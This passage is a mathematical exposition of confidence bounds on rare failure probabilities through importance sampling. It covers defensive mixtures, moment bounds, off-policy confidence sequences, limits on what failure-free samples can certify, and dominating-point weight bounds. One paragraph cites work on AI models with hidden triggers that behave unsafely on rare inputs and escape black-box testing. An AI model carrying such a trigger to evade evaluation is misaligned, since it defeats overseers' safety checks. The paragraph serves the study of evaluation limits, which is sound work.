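μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V̂ ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)(1−α)).

Their theorem's statement prints the last term differently, but this is the form that the proof establishes.

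With no failures in 10,000 draws, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the first two terms are zero, so the bound equals the third term, 1.7×10⁻³. Naive sampling with the same number of draws gives a bound of 3.0×10⁻⁴, nearly six times lower. Thinning the mixture sample would give 6.0×10⁻⁴, still twice the naive bound.

That factor of two has a simple explanation. Thinning keeps a failing draw x with probability

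(1−α) w(x) = (1−α)p(x)/q(x),

which is exactly the probability that x came from the p part of the mixture rather than from s. The number of kept failures therefore has the same distribution as the number of failures among the draws from p. The thinned bound is as good as naive sampling with about (1−α)n draws, and the draws from the surrogate contribute nothing to it. Any improvement has to come from the variance term in the empirical Bernstein bound.

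Dietrich and colleagues report faster convergence than naive sampling. They argue that in the ideal case the variance approaches zero and the margin shrinks like 1/n, whereas the binomial bound's margin shrinks like 1/√n. Their first test is an adaptive cruise control problem in which a car must brake to avoid hitting the one ahead. They computed the supposedly safe set of starting states for a deceleration of 8 m/s², then simulated a car that manages only 3 m/s². They estimated the true failure probability at about 0.00845 from 10⁸ naive samples. On a log-log plot, the gap between their bound and the true probability fell with a slope close to −1.0, compared with about −0.5 for the binomial bound, and the choice of α made little difference.

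The second test is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It must climb above 0.92 m within the first second, stay there, and never exceed 1.5 m. With a million draws, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound from weighted samples was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. The surrogate missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85% of the draws came from p.

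Failures are common in both tests; a million naive draws of the quadrotor problem contain almost 14,000. When failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the naive binomial bound at 95% confidence is 3/n, compared with 17/n for the mixture with α = 0.5. Even if the surrogate is perfect and μ is small, the mixture gives a tighter bound only when n exceeds about 90/μ, and by then naive sampling would already have found about 90 failures. A smaller α lowers this break-even point, but never below about 18 failures. Showing that μ is below 10⁻⁸ with the α = 0.5 mixture would take at least 1.7 billion draws, more than five times as many as naive sampling would need.

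The 1/n rate eventually ends too. Even when s is perfect, Z varies because some draws come from p and nearly all of those are harmless. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is at least μ²(1/q(F) − 1), and q(F) is at most α + (1−α)μ. For α = 0.5, the standard deviation is therefore at least about μ. With μ = 0.00845 and 95% confidence, the variance term exceeds the last term from a little under 600,000 draws onward, and the margin then shrinks like 1/√n. It remains smaller than the binomial margin, which is proportional to √μ instead of μ. The method is therefore good at making the estimate of a failure probability more precise when naive sampling can already detect that probability.

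Defensive mixtures also protect against a bad surrogate. In a test in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), on a residual network with 62 inputs and a failure probability of about 6×10⁻⁵, two learned proposals without a defensive component estimated that probability as zero. In the two-tail problem, suppose the tester draws half of the 10,000 inputs from p and half from N(4,1). There is a 45% chance that none falls in the left tail. In that case, the estimate is again about six times too low, but the empirical Bernstein bound is about 1.8×10⁻³, safely above the true probability.

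### Bounding the second moment instead

The tester can manage with less than a weight bound. Suppose the only proven fact is that E_q[Z²] ≤ m₂. Because Z is never negative, and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, any λ > 0 satisfies

E_q[e^(−λZ)] ≤ 1 − λμ + λ²m₂/2 ≤ exp(−λμ + λ²m₂/2).

Markov's inequality, applied to exp(−λnμ̂), then limits the probability that μ̂ falls short of μ by t or more to exp(−nλt + nλ²m₂/2). The best choice is λ = t/m₂, which makes the limit exp(−nt²/(2m₂)). Setting this equal to δ gives

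μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2m₂ ln(1/δ)/n).

Maurer (2003) published the underlying inequality in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, and *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) contains this short proof. Individual weights may be unbounded, because a very large weight can only raise the estimate, which does not invalidate an upper confidence bound.

In the normal example m₂ is 5.53×10⁻⁹, and the bound is 3.35×10⁻⁵, close to the thinned binomial. The inequality also improves on the earlier Chebyshev calculation. If the squared relative error of one draw is at most r², then m₂ ≤ (1+r²)μ², and solving for μ gives

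μ ≤ μ̂ / (1 − √(2(1+r²) ln(1/δ)/n)),

provided the denominator is positive. With r² = 4.5 and n = 10,000, μ is at most 1.06 times the estimate at 95% confidence, where Chebyshev's inequality gave 1.11. The difference is much larger at high confidence. For δ = 10⁻⁶ the factor is 1.14, while Chebyshev's inequality would need 450 million draws to give 1.11.

The measured second moment can't replace m₂, for the same reason that the largest observed weight can't replace B. In the two-tail problem the true second moment is 5.8×10⁶, so with 10,000 draws the margin is about 59, which is useless for bounding a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

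Statisticians have developed truncated and robust means for heavy-tailed data. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, study the plain weighted average when only a moment of the weights is known to be finite. If the variance is finite, making δ ten times smaller requires ten times as many samples for the same two-sided accuracy, and they construct examples where this cannot be improved. Capping the weights at a suitable level makes the required number of samples grow only logarithmically in 1/δ. For an upper bound on a failure probability, the inequality above already gives logarithmic growth without capping, because the extra samples are needed only to control overestimates, which do not invalidate an upper bound.

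Capping can still make the upper bound less erratic, but it biases the estimate downwards, and the tester has to add the bias back. Capping each Z at M lowers the mean by at most m₂/(4M), since z − M never exceeds z²/(4M), so the correction also requires m₂. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) makes the general point that the truncated mean is not entirely data-driven, because the analyst must supply a moment bound, and extends this point to two other robust estimators, median-of-means and Catoni's. *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009), for example, assumes a known limit on the variance and an initial guess within a known distance of the mean.

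### Bounding the non-failures

Research on off-policy evaluation provides an upper bound that requires no limit on the weights or their moments. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would have performed. The old rule corresponds to q, the new rule to p, and a reward between 0 and 1 to the failure indicator 1_F. Lower bounds on the average reward are relatively easy, because a weighted reward is never negative. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) get an upper bound by putting a lower bound on the average of one minus the reward and subtracting it from 1, in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. They credit this "mirroring trick" to Thomas and colleagues.

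For failure testing, the trick replaces Z with

Y = (1 − 1_F(X)) w(X),

the weight of a draw that did not fail. Its mean is 1−μ if q is positive wherever p is, and lower otherwise. If q misses a region, the lower bound on the non-failures drops and the upper bound on μ rises, so the error is on the safe side.

Markov's inequality alone would give μ ≤ 1 − δȲ, where Ȳ is the average of Y. When Ȳ is near 1, this bound is about 0.95, which is of no use. The modern methods imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate value c for μ. The gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each draw by

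1 + λ(Y − (1−c)), with 0 ≤ λ < 1/(1−c).

The tester's money stays positive however large the weights are, because Y is never negative. If μ is at least c, the money does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The tester rejects c if the money reaches 1/δ, and the smallest rejected value is an upper confidence bound on μ.

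With q = p and no failures, Y is always 1. As λ approaches its limit, each draw multiplies the money by 1/(1−c), and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), the ordinary zero-failure bound. No other proposal can be designed to improve on this, because Jensen's inequality limits the average growth of the logarithm of the money to ln((1−μ)/(1−c)) per draw, which is about c − μ when both are small. For the logarithm to reach ln 20 after n draws, c typically has to be at least μ + 3/n.

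Most proposals do much worse. With the half-and-half mixture of p and N(4,1), Y is close to 2 for most draws from p and close to 0 for most draws from N(4,1). The gambler must therefore detect a small shift in the mean of a very noisy quantity. Even with well-chosen bets, the upper bound after 10,000 draws is about 0.02, compared with 3.0×10⁻⁴ for naive sampling.

Much of this noise can be removed because the mean of w is known to be exactly 1. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) lets the gambler bet on w − 1 as well. A bet against large weights could bankrupt the gambler if the weights were unbounded, so the paper's main method requires a known maximum weight B. If the second bet exactly cancels the weights of non-failures, the multiplier becomes 1 + λ(c − Z), which depends only on the weights of failures. λ can then be as large as 1/(B−c), and at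 that value the bound with no failures is B(1−δ^(1/n)), the same as the thinned binomial bound but without random thinning.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues tighten the bound without using a maximum weight. They subtract a prediction of each outcome but cap the amount subtracted at a chosen level k, and the bound is valid for any k. If the tester predicts that no input fails and sets k = 2 for the half-and-half mixture, a sample with no failures gives a bound of 3(1−δ^(1/n)), or 9.0×10⁻⁴, which is much lower than 0.02 but still above the naive bound. They prefer to avoid the maximum weight because it may apply to very few cases. In their example, a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group, so most weights are 5 and the maximum is 1,000.

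These methods produce confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. An ordinary confidence bound assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. If the tester instead keeps sampling until the bound drops below a target, there is more than one chance for the bound to be wrong, and the stated confidence no longer holds. A confidence sequence stays valid when the tester stops this way. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also allow q to change during the experiment, as long as each choice depends only on earlier draws.

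Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, extends the approach to weights with infinite variance. In one of his simulations, a single large weight at around the 100,000th example undid all the convergence of an empirical Bernstein sequence, while his own sequence continued to converge. His method adapts to tails of unknown heaviness because the mean of the weighted outcome is at most 1. A theorem of Bahadur and Savage makes this impossible without a limit on the mean, so Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, assume a known bound on the variance. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) still lists large weights as a weakness of direct weighting, and warns that clipping them breaks the unbiasedness argument unless the analyst accounts for the bias.

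When p and q are both known, the tester can account for that bias exactly. For any cutoff R fixed in advance,

μ ≤ E_q[Z · 1(w ≤ R)] + P(X ∈ F and w(X) > R),

where the last probability is under p. The first term has weight bound R, so any of the earlier bounds applies to it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* bounds the equivalent of the second term by one minus the average clipped weight, which is again a bound on what the sample has failed to cover. In failure testing, the tester can compute a limit on it from p, q and an outer approximation of F, without running the system.

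Suppose the tester knows that failures occur only at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −8, and draws samples from N(4,1). The weight exceeds 10¹⁷ at x = −8 and grows without limit as x decreases, so it has no finite bound. But with R = e⁻⁸, the second term is at most the probability of x ≤ −8, which is 6×10⁻¹⁶. If none of 10,000 draws fails, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1.0×10⁻⁷, about 3,000 times lower than naive sampling would give. If the tester knew nothing about where failures occur, the second term would have to cover every input with a weight above e⁻⁸, which is nearly all of the input distribution.

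## What the proposal must already know about the failures

The tightest bounds so far relied on knowing where failures cannot occur. Without such knowledge, no proposal gives a tighter bound than naive sampling when no failures are observed.

### The floor for a sample without failures

Suppose the tester decides in advance to report a number u if none of n draws from q fails. For a failure set F, this outcome has probability (1−q(F))ⁿ, where q(F) is the probability that one draw from q fails. If that probability exceeds δ and p(F) is above u, the report is wrong too often. So u must be at least the largest p(F) among the failure sets that are still possible and satisfy

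(1−q(F))ⁿ > δ.

This value is also sufficient, provided the tester reports the trivial bound of 1 whenever a draw fails. The condition on F is equivalent to q(F) < β, where β = 1−δ^(1/n) is the bound that naive sampling gives after n draws with no failures, about 3/n at 95% confidence.

Now suppose that every set of inputs is a possible failure set. The worst one packs as much p-probability as it can into a q-probability of β. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about hypothesis tests, that set consists of the inputs with the largest weights, {x : w(x) ≥ t} for some cutoff t. Its probability under p is at least β. If t is 1 or more, every weight in the set is at least 1, so p(F) ≥ q(F) = β. If t is below 1, every weight outside the set is below 1, so the outside has at most as much probability under p as under q, and the inside has at least as much. Either way,

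u ≥ 1−δ^(1/n),

with equality when q = p. Any other proposal makes the floor higher.

The increase can be large. If inputs are standard normal and none of 10,000 draws from N(4,1) fails, the worst set is a left tail, because the weight falls as x rises. Draws from N(4,1) land below 0.57 with probability β = 3.0×10⁻⁴, but 71% of the input distribution lies there. A tester who knows nothing about F therefore cannot report an upper bound below 0.71. For the half-and-half mixture of p and N(4,1), the same calculation gives 6.0×10⁻⁴. Thinning already achieved this bound, so no other analysis of a failure-free mixture sample could lower it.

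### Choosing tests adaptively

The argument assumed independent draws from a fixed q, but the floor is no lower if the tester chooses each input after seeing which earlier ones passed, or tests a carefully spaced grid.

To see why, cut the input space into cells that each have a tiny probability under p, and let each cell fail independently with probability m. A query in a new cell then fails with probability m, whatever the earlier results were, and a query in a cell that has already passed cannot fail. All n queries therefore pass with probability at least (1−m)ⁿ, while p(F) is almost exactly m. If the tester reports some u below β after n passes, choose m between u and β. Averaged over the random failure sets, the report is then wrong with probability above δ, so it is wrong that often for at least one F.

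The tester may also let the reported bound depend on which inputs passed, which can occasionally make it smaller. By the same argument, on a system that never fails, the bound is below m with probability at most δ/(1−m)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, it is below 1/n in at most 14% of runs and at least 2.3/n in at least half of runs.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a similar random construction for AI models with a hidden trigger, a set of inputs on which the model behaves unsafely. A random function places the trigger so that each query hits it with probability ε, and summing these probabilities shows that m adaptive queries hit it with probability at most mε. The same sum would put the floor here at 0.95/n, but multiplying the independent probabilities that each query misses raises it to 3/n. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) applies the sum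 to functions of binary inputs and concludes that certifying an arbitrary function takes a number of queries exponential in the size of the certificate, a set of coordinates that fixes the function's output.

Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, studies how to decide whether an AI system's reliability is above one threshold or below a lower one when the same query can succeed once and fail the next time. Wang proves that when the permitted error is small, adaptive querying is no more efficient, to leading order, than random querying with a good stopping rule. With that rule, distinguishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁸ at 5% error takes roughly 500 million queries.

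### When the sample contains failures

Finding some failures does not remove the problem, because others may remain. Let F be the true failure set and H a separate set of inputs that the tester cannot rule out. F and F ∪ H give identical results unless a draw lands in H. If F ∪ H were the truth, a valid rule would have to report at least p(F) + p(H) with probability 1−δ. When F is the truth, it must therefore report at least that much with probability at least

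(1−q(H))ⁿ − δ.

At 95% confidence this is about one half when q(H) is 0.59/n. If every H is possible, the Neyman–Pearson argument, applied outside F, shows that some such H has a p-probability of at least

(0.59/n) × (1−μ)/(1−q(F)).

The last factor exceeds 1 for any proposal that samples failures more often than p does, because sampling known failures gives no information about the other inputs.

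In the normal example, suppose the only failures are at x ≥ 4, and let H be the set of all x ≤ 0.15. H contains 56% of the input distribution, but ten thousand draws from N(4,1) usually miss it. An upper bound that is valid for every failure set would therefore have to be at least 0.56 in about half of all samples, even though μ is 3.17×10⁻⁵ and each sample contains about 5,000 failures. The tight intervals in the earlier examples were valid only because nothing at x < 4 could fail.

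A tester can bound the two parts separately, using importance sampling in the region where failures are known and naive sampling everywhere else. If the tester splits δ equally between the two bounds, a failure-free sample of n draws from the rest adds about 3.7/n to the total bound. For a target of 10⁻⁸, this part alone needs at least 370 million draws, however precisely the tester has measured the known failures.

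### What a restriction buys

Suppose the tester can prove that all failures lie in a region R where w(x) ≤ B. Then every possible F satisfies

p(F) = ∫_F w(x) q(x) dx ≤ B q(F),

so any F with q(F) < β has p(F) below Bβ. The zero-failure bound improves by exactly the factor B, as it did with thinning. No rule can do better if R contains enough inputs with weights close to B. For N(4,1) and failures confined to x ≥ 4, the worst possible set is a thin slice just above 4, and its probability is within 0.2% of Bβ.

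B cannot be arbitrarily small. Integrating w over the whole region gives p(R) ≤ B q(R) ≤ B, with equality throughout when q is p restricted to R. The best possible zero-failure bound from this knowledge is therefore roughly

p(R) × 3/n.

The first factor is the upper bound on μ from the proof alone, since μ can't exceed p(R). The second is the upper bound that n naive tests would give with no proof.

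| What the tester knows | Proposal | Bound after 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | N(4,1) | 0.71 |
| Nothing | Half p, half N(4,1) | 6.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Nothing | p | 3.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Failures only at x ≥ 4 | N(4,1) | 1.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Failures only at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −4 | p restricted to that region | 1.9×10⁻⁸ |
| Failures only at x ≥ 4 | p restricted to that region | 9.5×10⁻⁹ |

Naive sampling takes 3.0×10⁸ draws to show that μ is below 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. To show this with 10,000 draws, the tester needs B to be at most 3.3×10⁻⁵, which requires a proof that at least 99.9967% of the input distribution is safe. Knowing that failures occur only at x ≥ 4 is just enough, because that region has probability 3.17×10⁻⁵. If failures could also occur at x ≤ −4, the tester would need twice as many draws.

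### Measuring the knowledge in nats

B describes the worst case over the whole failure set. To ask how many draws a good estimate needs, an average is more informative, such as the relative entropy D that Choi and Glynn use. It is also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_F to q, where p_F is the ideal proposal, p restricted to F and rescaled:

D = E[ln(p_F(X)/q(X))] = ln(1/μ) − E[ln(q(X)/p(X))],

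where X is a natural failure, that is, a draw from p_F. The unit of D is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, also find that the required sample size is roughly e^D.

Under naive sampling, q equals p, so D is ln(1/μ), or 18.4 nats for μ = 10⁻⁸. A sample of 10,000 draws covers ln(10,000) = 9.2 nats, half of that. The proposal has to reduce D by the other 9.2 nats, which means making natural failures 10,000 times as likely as p does, in geometric average.

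For Gaussian inputs, much of this information is about direction. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, calculate the cost of a misdirected proposal when the failures fill a half-space. If the half-space has probability 10⁻⁸ under a standard Gaussian, natural failures lie on average 5.78 from the centre, measured perpendicular to the boundary. A proposal that shifts the Gaussian at an angle θ to that perpendicular then supplies at most

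½ × 5.78² × cos²θ = 16.7 cos²θ nats.

An angle of up to 42° is enough to supply 9.2 nats, but a random direction in 15 dimensions, the number in the driving test, supplies only 1.1 nats on average.

The divergence has to start from p_F, and Chatterjee and Diaconis treat this case separately. Their main theorem covers general functions and uses the divergence from p itself to q. It limits the absolute error, which says little about a rare failure. With q = p that divergence is zero, and the absolute error is indeed small, simply because μ is. A separate theorem for indicator functions such as 1_F concerns the ratio μ̂/μ. For n = e^(D+t) with t ≥ 0, it states that

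E|μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(p_F(X)/q(X)) > D + t/2).

Conversely, for n = e^(D−t) and any ε between 0 and 1, the chance that μ̂ reaches (1−ε)μ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(p_F(X)/q(X)) ≤ D − t/2)/(1−ε).

Both results are sharp only when the log ratio stays close to its average D, and the error limits are loose. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the first term shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Under naive sampling, the log ratio is constant and the second term vanishes, but the theorem still guarantees an average error of 10% only with 10,000/μ draws, when fewer than 100/μ are enough.

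Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem by estimating the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The probability is 1.5×10⁻¹⁷, and their definition of D gives 1.6 nats, so e^D is about 5, and about 500 draws give a relative error of 10%. They wrongly put the probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and e^D near 10²⁸, which they call an impossible sample size. With naive sampling, D would be 38.7 nats, so using the biased coin reduces it by about 37.

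### Where the average misleads

When the log ratio varies widely between failures, e^D can be far from the required sample size. In the two-tail problem, with failures at x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6 and draws from N(4,1), D is 26.6 nats, so e^D gives an estimate of 3.5×10¹¹ draws. But five-sixths of the failure probability is in the left tail, which N(4,1) reaches about once in 7×10¹³ draws. The estimate is too low because D averages the log ratio over all failures, including those on the right, which are easy to sample.

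Beh and colleagues prove that, in a sequence of problems where μ may tend to zero, μ̂/μ converges to 1 if and only if w(X)/(nμ) tends to zero in probability for a natural failure X. This means n must be much larger than w(x)/μ for the failures that make up nearly all of μ. If the weights have a proven bound B, n much larger than B/μ is always enough, without further knowledge of F. They also prove that the number of failures in the sample must grow steadily, but that this is not sufficient. In the two-tail problem, for example, half of the draws fail, but the estimate is still six times too low.

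A small D doesn't guarantee a finite weight bound. Beh and colleagues study the Gaussian proposal with the smallest possible D, which has the same mean and variance as the natural failures. For failures at x ≥ 4, its mean is 4.23, its standard deviation is 0.22, and D is only 0.38 nats, compared with 1.46 for N(4,1). But its tail is so much thinner than p's that the weight grows without limit as x increases, and the weights have infinite variance. A rough estimate with this proposal takes very few draws, but the bounds based on B or the second moment don't apply to it. N(4,1) has a finite B despite its larger D.

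Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves lower limits on the sample size that do not require anything to tend to a limit. With p_F as the target, the result is that if

n < exp((D−a)/(1+ε))/(1+ε),

then with probability at least one half, either μ̂ exceeds μ by more than the fraction ε, or the estimate of D from the same weighted draws is wrong by more than a. For most proposals, the second possibility means that the theorem does not prove μ̂ itself wrong. Under naive sampling it does, because the estimate of D is then just μ̂/μ times ln(1/μ). With μ = 10⁻⁸, fewer than 3.2 million naive draws give an estimate that is off by more than 10% at least half the time.

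Sanz-Alonso also gives a version with the chi-square divergence, which for p_F and q is exactly the squared relative error of one draw. This version raises the figure from 3.2 million to 74 million, much closer to the truth. The chi-square version is therefore sharper for this purpose when the variance is finite. D is more useful when the variance is infinite or dominated by a few enormous weights.

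### What the theorems prove about measured variance

Since the tester cannot calculate D, Chatterjee and Diaconis also examine the measured variance as a test of convergence. Their warning against it, mentioned earlier, rests on a theorem. For any tolerance ε, there is a sample size n, no larger than

ε⁻² × 2^(1+ε⁻³),

at which the measured variance of the average is below ε with probability at least 1−4ε. The same n works for every target, every proposal and every function whose mean square under the target is at most 1.

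This result is a proof of principle, because the limit on n is about 2×10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1. It also concerns the absolute variance, whereas estimating a rare failure requires dividing by μ̂². Chatterjee and Diaconis suspect that such normalised versions fail in the same way but have no proof. The two-tail theorem of Arief and colleagues proves this for rare failures by showing that the measured relative error stays bounded while the true relative error blows up.

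The paper that suggests monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total also contains a counterexample. The proposal is uniform on the numbers 1 to N, and the target puts about half its probability on N and spreads the rest evenly over the other numbers. Until the sample size n is comparable to N, the sample usually contains only equal weights, so the largest share is tiny even though the estimate misses about half of the total.

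### Knowledge that qualifies

The missing information has to come from outside the sample, and it has to rule out possible failure sets rather than make them seem unlikely. The most direct kind is a proven safe region. Formal verification or a physical argument may show that no failure occurs outside some region R, and p(R) then limits the gain. R is an outer approximation of F, so it may contain harmless inputs, which reduce efficiency but do not affect validity.

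A tester can obtain such a proof using the predictor's trained parameters. The weights and biases of a neural network, or the split rules of a tree ensemble, allow the tester to describe F by equations and inequalities. An optimisation solver can then prove that no failure lies closer to the centre of the input distribution than a given point. The next two sections explain how this leads to a weight bound.

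Knowing the shape of F can help even more than knowing a fixed region, because one passing test then shows that many other inputs also pass. Orthogonal monotonicity, for example, means that raising any coordinate of a failing input leaves it failing. In one dimension, F must then be a half-line [c, ∞) with c unknown. If 10,000 draws from N(4,1) produce no failures, they give an upper bound of 3.0×10⁻⁴ on the probability of F under N(4,1). The corresponding lower bound on c is 7.43, which gives an upper bound on μ of about 5×10⁻¹⁴. Even without statistics, a single passing test at x = 5.62 proves that μ is below 10⁻⁸. In higher dimensions the gain is smaller, because a passing test rules out failure only at inputs that are no larger in any coordinate.

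Growth conditions work similarly. If the output g can change by at most L per unit of distance, and g at a tested input is 1 below the failure threshold, then no input within a distance of 1/L can fail. The tester needs the value of g for this, because a pass/fail label does not reveal how close the input came to failing.

These assumptions need separate justification, such as a proof from the model's structure or an argument from physics, because sampling cannot verify them at the required precision. If a tester checks a million random pairs of inputs and finds no violation of monotonicity, the test shows only that violations have a probability below about 3×10⁻⁶ for such pairs. A failure region of probability 10⁻⁸ could easily lie where monotonicity is violated.

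### Past failures alone

Past failures show that F contains certain points, but however many there are, they don't rule out failures at other inputs. They help the tester choose a proposal and prove lower bounds on μ. A proposal built from them may happen to have a very small D and give an excellent estimate, but the same failures are consistent with any larger failure set, including one for which the estimate is far too low.

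A classifier trained on past failures and passes has the same limitation. Dietrich and colleagues fit a Gaussian process (a statistical model of an unknown function) to pass/fail labels and enclose the predicted failures in a polytope (a region with flat sides). They expect this region to contain most failures but do not prove that it contains all of them. Their weight bound therefore comes from the defensive mixture and is above 1. To use the polytope as R, they would need to show that the failures outside it have negligible probability. Naive sampling would take 3 billion draws to show that this probability is below 10⁻⁹, ten times as many as it would take to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ directly.

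Failures that arose by chance under p are a partial exception. By the earlier Markov argument, one such failure gives an upper bound of w(X)/δ for a proposal fixed beforehand. Most stored failures did not arise this way. An optimiser that searches for crashes returns the easiest ones to find, and Arief and colleagues note that test cases taken from crash databases reflect only the history of human drivers.

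## Dominating points and the bound they place on the weights

For Gaussian inputs, a tester can prove a bound on the weights from a list of points, each with a certain hyperplane through it, if every failure lies beyond at least one of these hyperplanes. The points come from large deviations theory, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Rate functions and tilting

The rate function I(x) measures how unlikely an input is on a logarithmic scale. Arief and colleagues define it from the cumulant generating function of the input distribution, λ(s) = ln E_p[e^(s·X)], as the largest value that s·x − λ(s) takes over all vectors s. For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix C this gives

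I(x) = ½ (x−m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x−m),

which is half the squared distance from the mean in covariance units. An input three standard deviations from the mean has I = 4.5, whatever its direction. A linear change of coordinates turns any such distribution into a standard normal one and keeps hyperplanes flat. In the new coordinates I(x) = ½‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin.

Exponential tilting multiplies the density p(x) by e^(s·x − λ(s)). This favours inputs in the direction of s, and the λ(s) term keeps the total probability at 1. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean and leaves its covariance unchanged, so the proposal N(4,1) in the earlier examples is a standard normal tilted with s = 4. In several dimensions, moving the mean to a point a gives the weight

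w(x) = exp(½‖a‖² − a·x) = exp(−I(a) − a·(x−a)).

The weight at a is e^(−I(a)). Arief and colleagues call the remaining quantity, a·(x−a), the overshoot. A positive overshoot makes the weight smaller than it is at a, and a negative one makes it larger. In the two-tail problem, with draws from N(4,1), the missed failure at −3.6 has a large weight because its overshoot is 4 × (−7.6) = −30.4.

Tilting also works for many other distributions. An appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* covers gamma, Laplace and Gaussian-mixture inputs. For example, if the input is exponential with mean 1 and failure means x ≥ 20, the tilted distribution is exponential with mean 20. Heavy-tailed inputs have no such tilt because λ(s) is infinite. If the inputs are independent and continuous, the appendix replaces each with the normal variable at the same percentile. This preserves the failure probability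 and orthogonal monotonicity, but it can make a flat failure boundary curved.

### What makes a point dominating

Take a failure a, and consider the hyperplane through it that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. The inputs on or beyond this hyperplane form the half-space

H_a = {x : a·(x−a) ≥ 0}.

No point in H_a is closer to the origin than a, so a is the most likely point in H_a. A dominating set is a set of failures, called dominating points, whose half-spaces together contain all of F but would not if any member were removed. Every dominating set includes the most likely failure, a*, because no other failure has a half-space that contains a*.

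A convex failure set F has a* as its only dominating point. Let x be any failure. By convexity, the whole segment from a* to x consists of failures. Moving from a* to a* + t(x−a*), for small t > 0, changes the rate function by about t a*·(x−a*). If this were negative, the move would reach a failure more likely than a*, which is impossible because a* is the most likely failure. So a*·(x−a*) ≥ 0 for every x in F, and H_{a*} contains the whole set.

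In the two-tail problem, the half-space of the dominating point 4 is x ≥ 4, which leaves out the failures at x ≤ −3.6, so those need a second dominating point at −3.6. Disconnected sets often need several points for this reason, but one point is enough for failures in [4,5] and [6,7] because both intervals lie in x ≥ 4. The set where x₁ ≥ 4 or x₂ ≥ 5 is connected but needs two points, (4,0) and (0,5).

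The standard proposal, which dates from a 1990 paper by Sadowsky and Bucklew, is a mixture of tilts, one towards each dominating point. Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, later worked out when a single tilt is logarithmically efficient. Under their condition, for standard normal inputs and failure sets with regular boundaries, the tilt towards a* is efficient exactly when no failure lies within 2‖a*‖ of −a*. In the two-tail family, with failures at x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, this condition becomes k ≥ 3, the same threshold that Arief and colleagues found.

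The half-space H_{a*} lies outside that ball and touches it only at a*, so the half-space condition is stricter than efficiency requires. With k = 3.2, for example, N(γ,1) is efficient, but its weights on the left tail are unbounded. A tester who wants a proven B still needs the stricter condition.

Dieker and Mandjes also give an example in which the best single tilt is no better than naive sampling. The same is true of failures at |x| ≥ γ. Any shift towards one tail raises the weights in the other, and the best shift on an exponential scale is zero.

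### The weight bound

Suppose the tester has found all r dominating points a₁, …, a_r and draws from an equal mixture of r Gaussians with these means. Any failure x lies in the half-space of at least one of the points, say a_j. The mixture density is at least the contribution of that one component, so

q(x) ≥ (1/r) p(x) exp(I(a_j) + a_j·(x−a_j)) ≥ (1/r) p(x) e^(I(a_j)) ≥ (1/r) p(x) e^(I(a*)).

The second inequality holds because the overshoot is not negative in H_{a_j}, and the third because a* has the smallest rate of any failure. Dividing p(x) by q(x) gives

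w(x) ≤ r e^(−I(a*)) for every x in F.

Bai and colleagues use this inequality in proving an efficiency theorem in their 2020 paper on neural networks and random forests. The inequality also gives the B that the finite-sample bounds require. The appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* proves the corresponding result for other tilted distributions and unequal mixtures. If a share α_j of the draws comes from component j, B is e^(−I(a*)) divided by the smallest α_j.

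Keeping each point's own rate in the argument gives a smaller bound. The weight is then at most the largest of the values e^(−I(a_j))/α_j. Shares proportional to e^(−I(a_j)) make these values equal, and the bound becomes

B = e^(−I(a₁)) + … + e^(−I(a_r)).

This sum never exceeds r e^(−I(a*)), and unlikely points add almost nothing to it.

The proof does not require the points to be failures, so any finite list of points gives a valid B if their half-spaces cover F or an outer approximation of F. The list must be complete, because the inequality may not hold at a failure that lies outside every half-space. For a neural network or tree ensemble, an optimisation solver can find the points and prove that none is missing.

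### What the efficiency theorems add

If every failure has a weight of at most B, then Z² ≤ BZ for each draw, so E_q[Z²] ≤ Bμ. The squared relative error of one draw is therefore at most B/μ − 1. An efficiency certificate follows if B/μ grows only polynomially as failures become rarer, so μ must not fall too far below e^(−I(a*)).

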